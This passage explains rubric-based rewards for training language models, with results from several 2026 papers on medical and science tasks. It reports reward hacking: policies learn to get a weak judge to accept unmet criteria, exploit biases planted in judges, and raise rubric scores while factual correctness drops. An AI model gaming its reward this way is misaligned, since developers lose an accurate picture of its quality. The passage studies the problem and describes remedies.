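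Developers can also mix checkers with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good response. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study that used checkers for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone.

### Turning written criteria into a reward

A rubric breaks the question "Is this a good answer?" into smaller questions that a judge can answer with yes or no. For the request to explain opportunity cost, it might contain these four criteria:

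| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Defines it as the value of the best alternative given up | 1.0 |
| Gives a concrete example | 0.7 |
| Doesn't treat it as simply the money spent | 0.9 |
| Mentions that it applies to time as well as money | 0.3 |

A language model judges each criterion, and the program calculates

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A reply that meets every criterion except the request for an example scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. If a rubric has only one criterion, such as "the final answer is 77", the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward of 1 or 0.

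*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used this approach to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. A stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10 worked slightly better overall than the weighted sum.

In a separate experiment, the team compared ways of training models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They then tested the models on 1,000 other prompts from the same set.

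| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives an overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Expert answers were much more useful as a source of criteria than as texts to imitate. A rubric can credit a response that makes the right points in different words. The experiment favours rubrics, though, because HealthBench also grades with a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, training on rubrics beat training on the judge's overall scores by a smaller margin, 7% in relative terms.

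### When the judge is wrong

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, as the judge in their training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues later used the same model as their example of a weak judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts but did not influence training.

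On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from the panel majority's on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B's differed on about 8% in both areas. These figures understate the problem during training, because the policy gains reward by getting the judge to accept criteria that it previously rejected.

Every 25 steps, the team therefore measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the judge had newly accepted.

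| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The reward kept rising, but the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

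The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to mark a criterion with several requirements as met when the response met only some of them. For example, a judge might give full credit for "defines opportunity cost and gives an example" to a reply that gives only an example. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Developers can improve a judge by training it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models apply each rubric, takes the median of their verdicts, and rewards the judge for matching that median. This makes judging a checkable task, although the judge may learn any mistakes that the frontier models share.

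Another approach is to find out which errors a policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test system for planting biases in a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

### When the rubric is wrong

Even a perfect judge can reward bad responses if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel members preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

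On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The exact numbers are uncertain because the judges were all language models and each setting had only one training run. But a preference for shorter answers can't explain the loss of factual correctness.

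The rubrics' weighting is a likely reason. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain, and only about 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a medical answer should mention, but they can't list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, so a rising HealthBench score isn't enough to rule out this problem.

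Adding up the criteria can also hide a serious omission. Under the opportunity cost rubric, a reply that never defines the term can still score 0.66 by meeting the other three criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical response that mentions calling 911 only after 2,165 characters. In its experiments, responses met more criteria after training but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by separate criteria from physicians.

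The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if a response meets all of them. This recovered about a third of the lost quality without rewording the criteria. Shortening the answers recovered almost none.

Developers can also compare responses instead of adding up points. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines these pairwise comparisons with a curriculum and uses no human preference data or stronger teacher. The method improved HealthBench scores by 14.6% over the base model, more than training with a separate rubric for each prompt did. In creative writing, people preferred the trained model to the base model 70.5% of the time. This result is more convincing than a rubric score because the model wasn't trained against those people's judgments.
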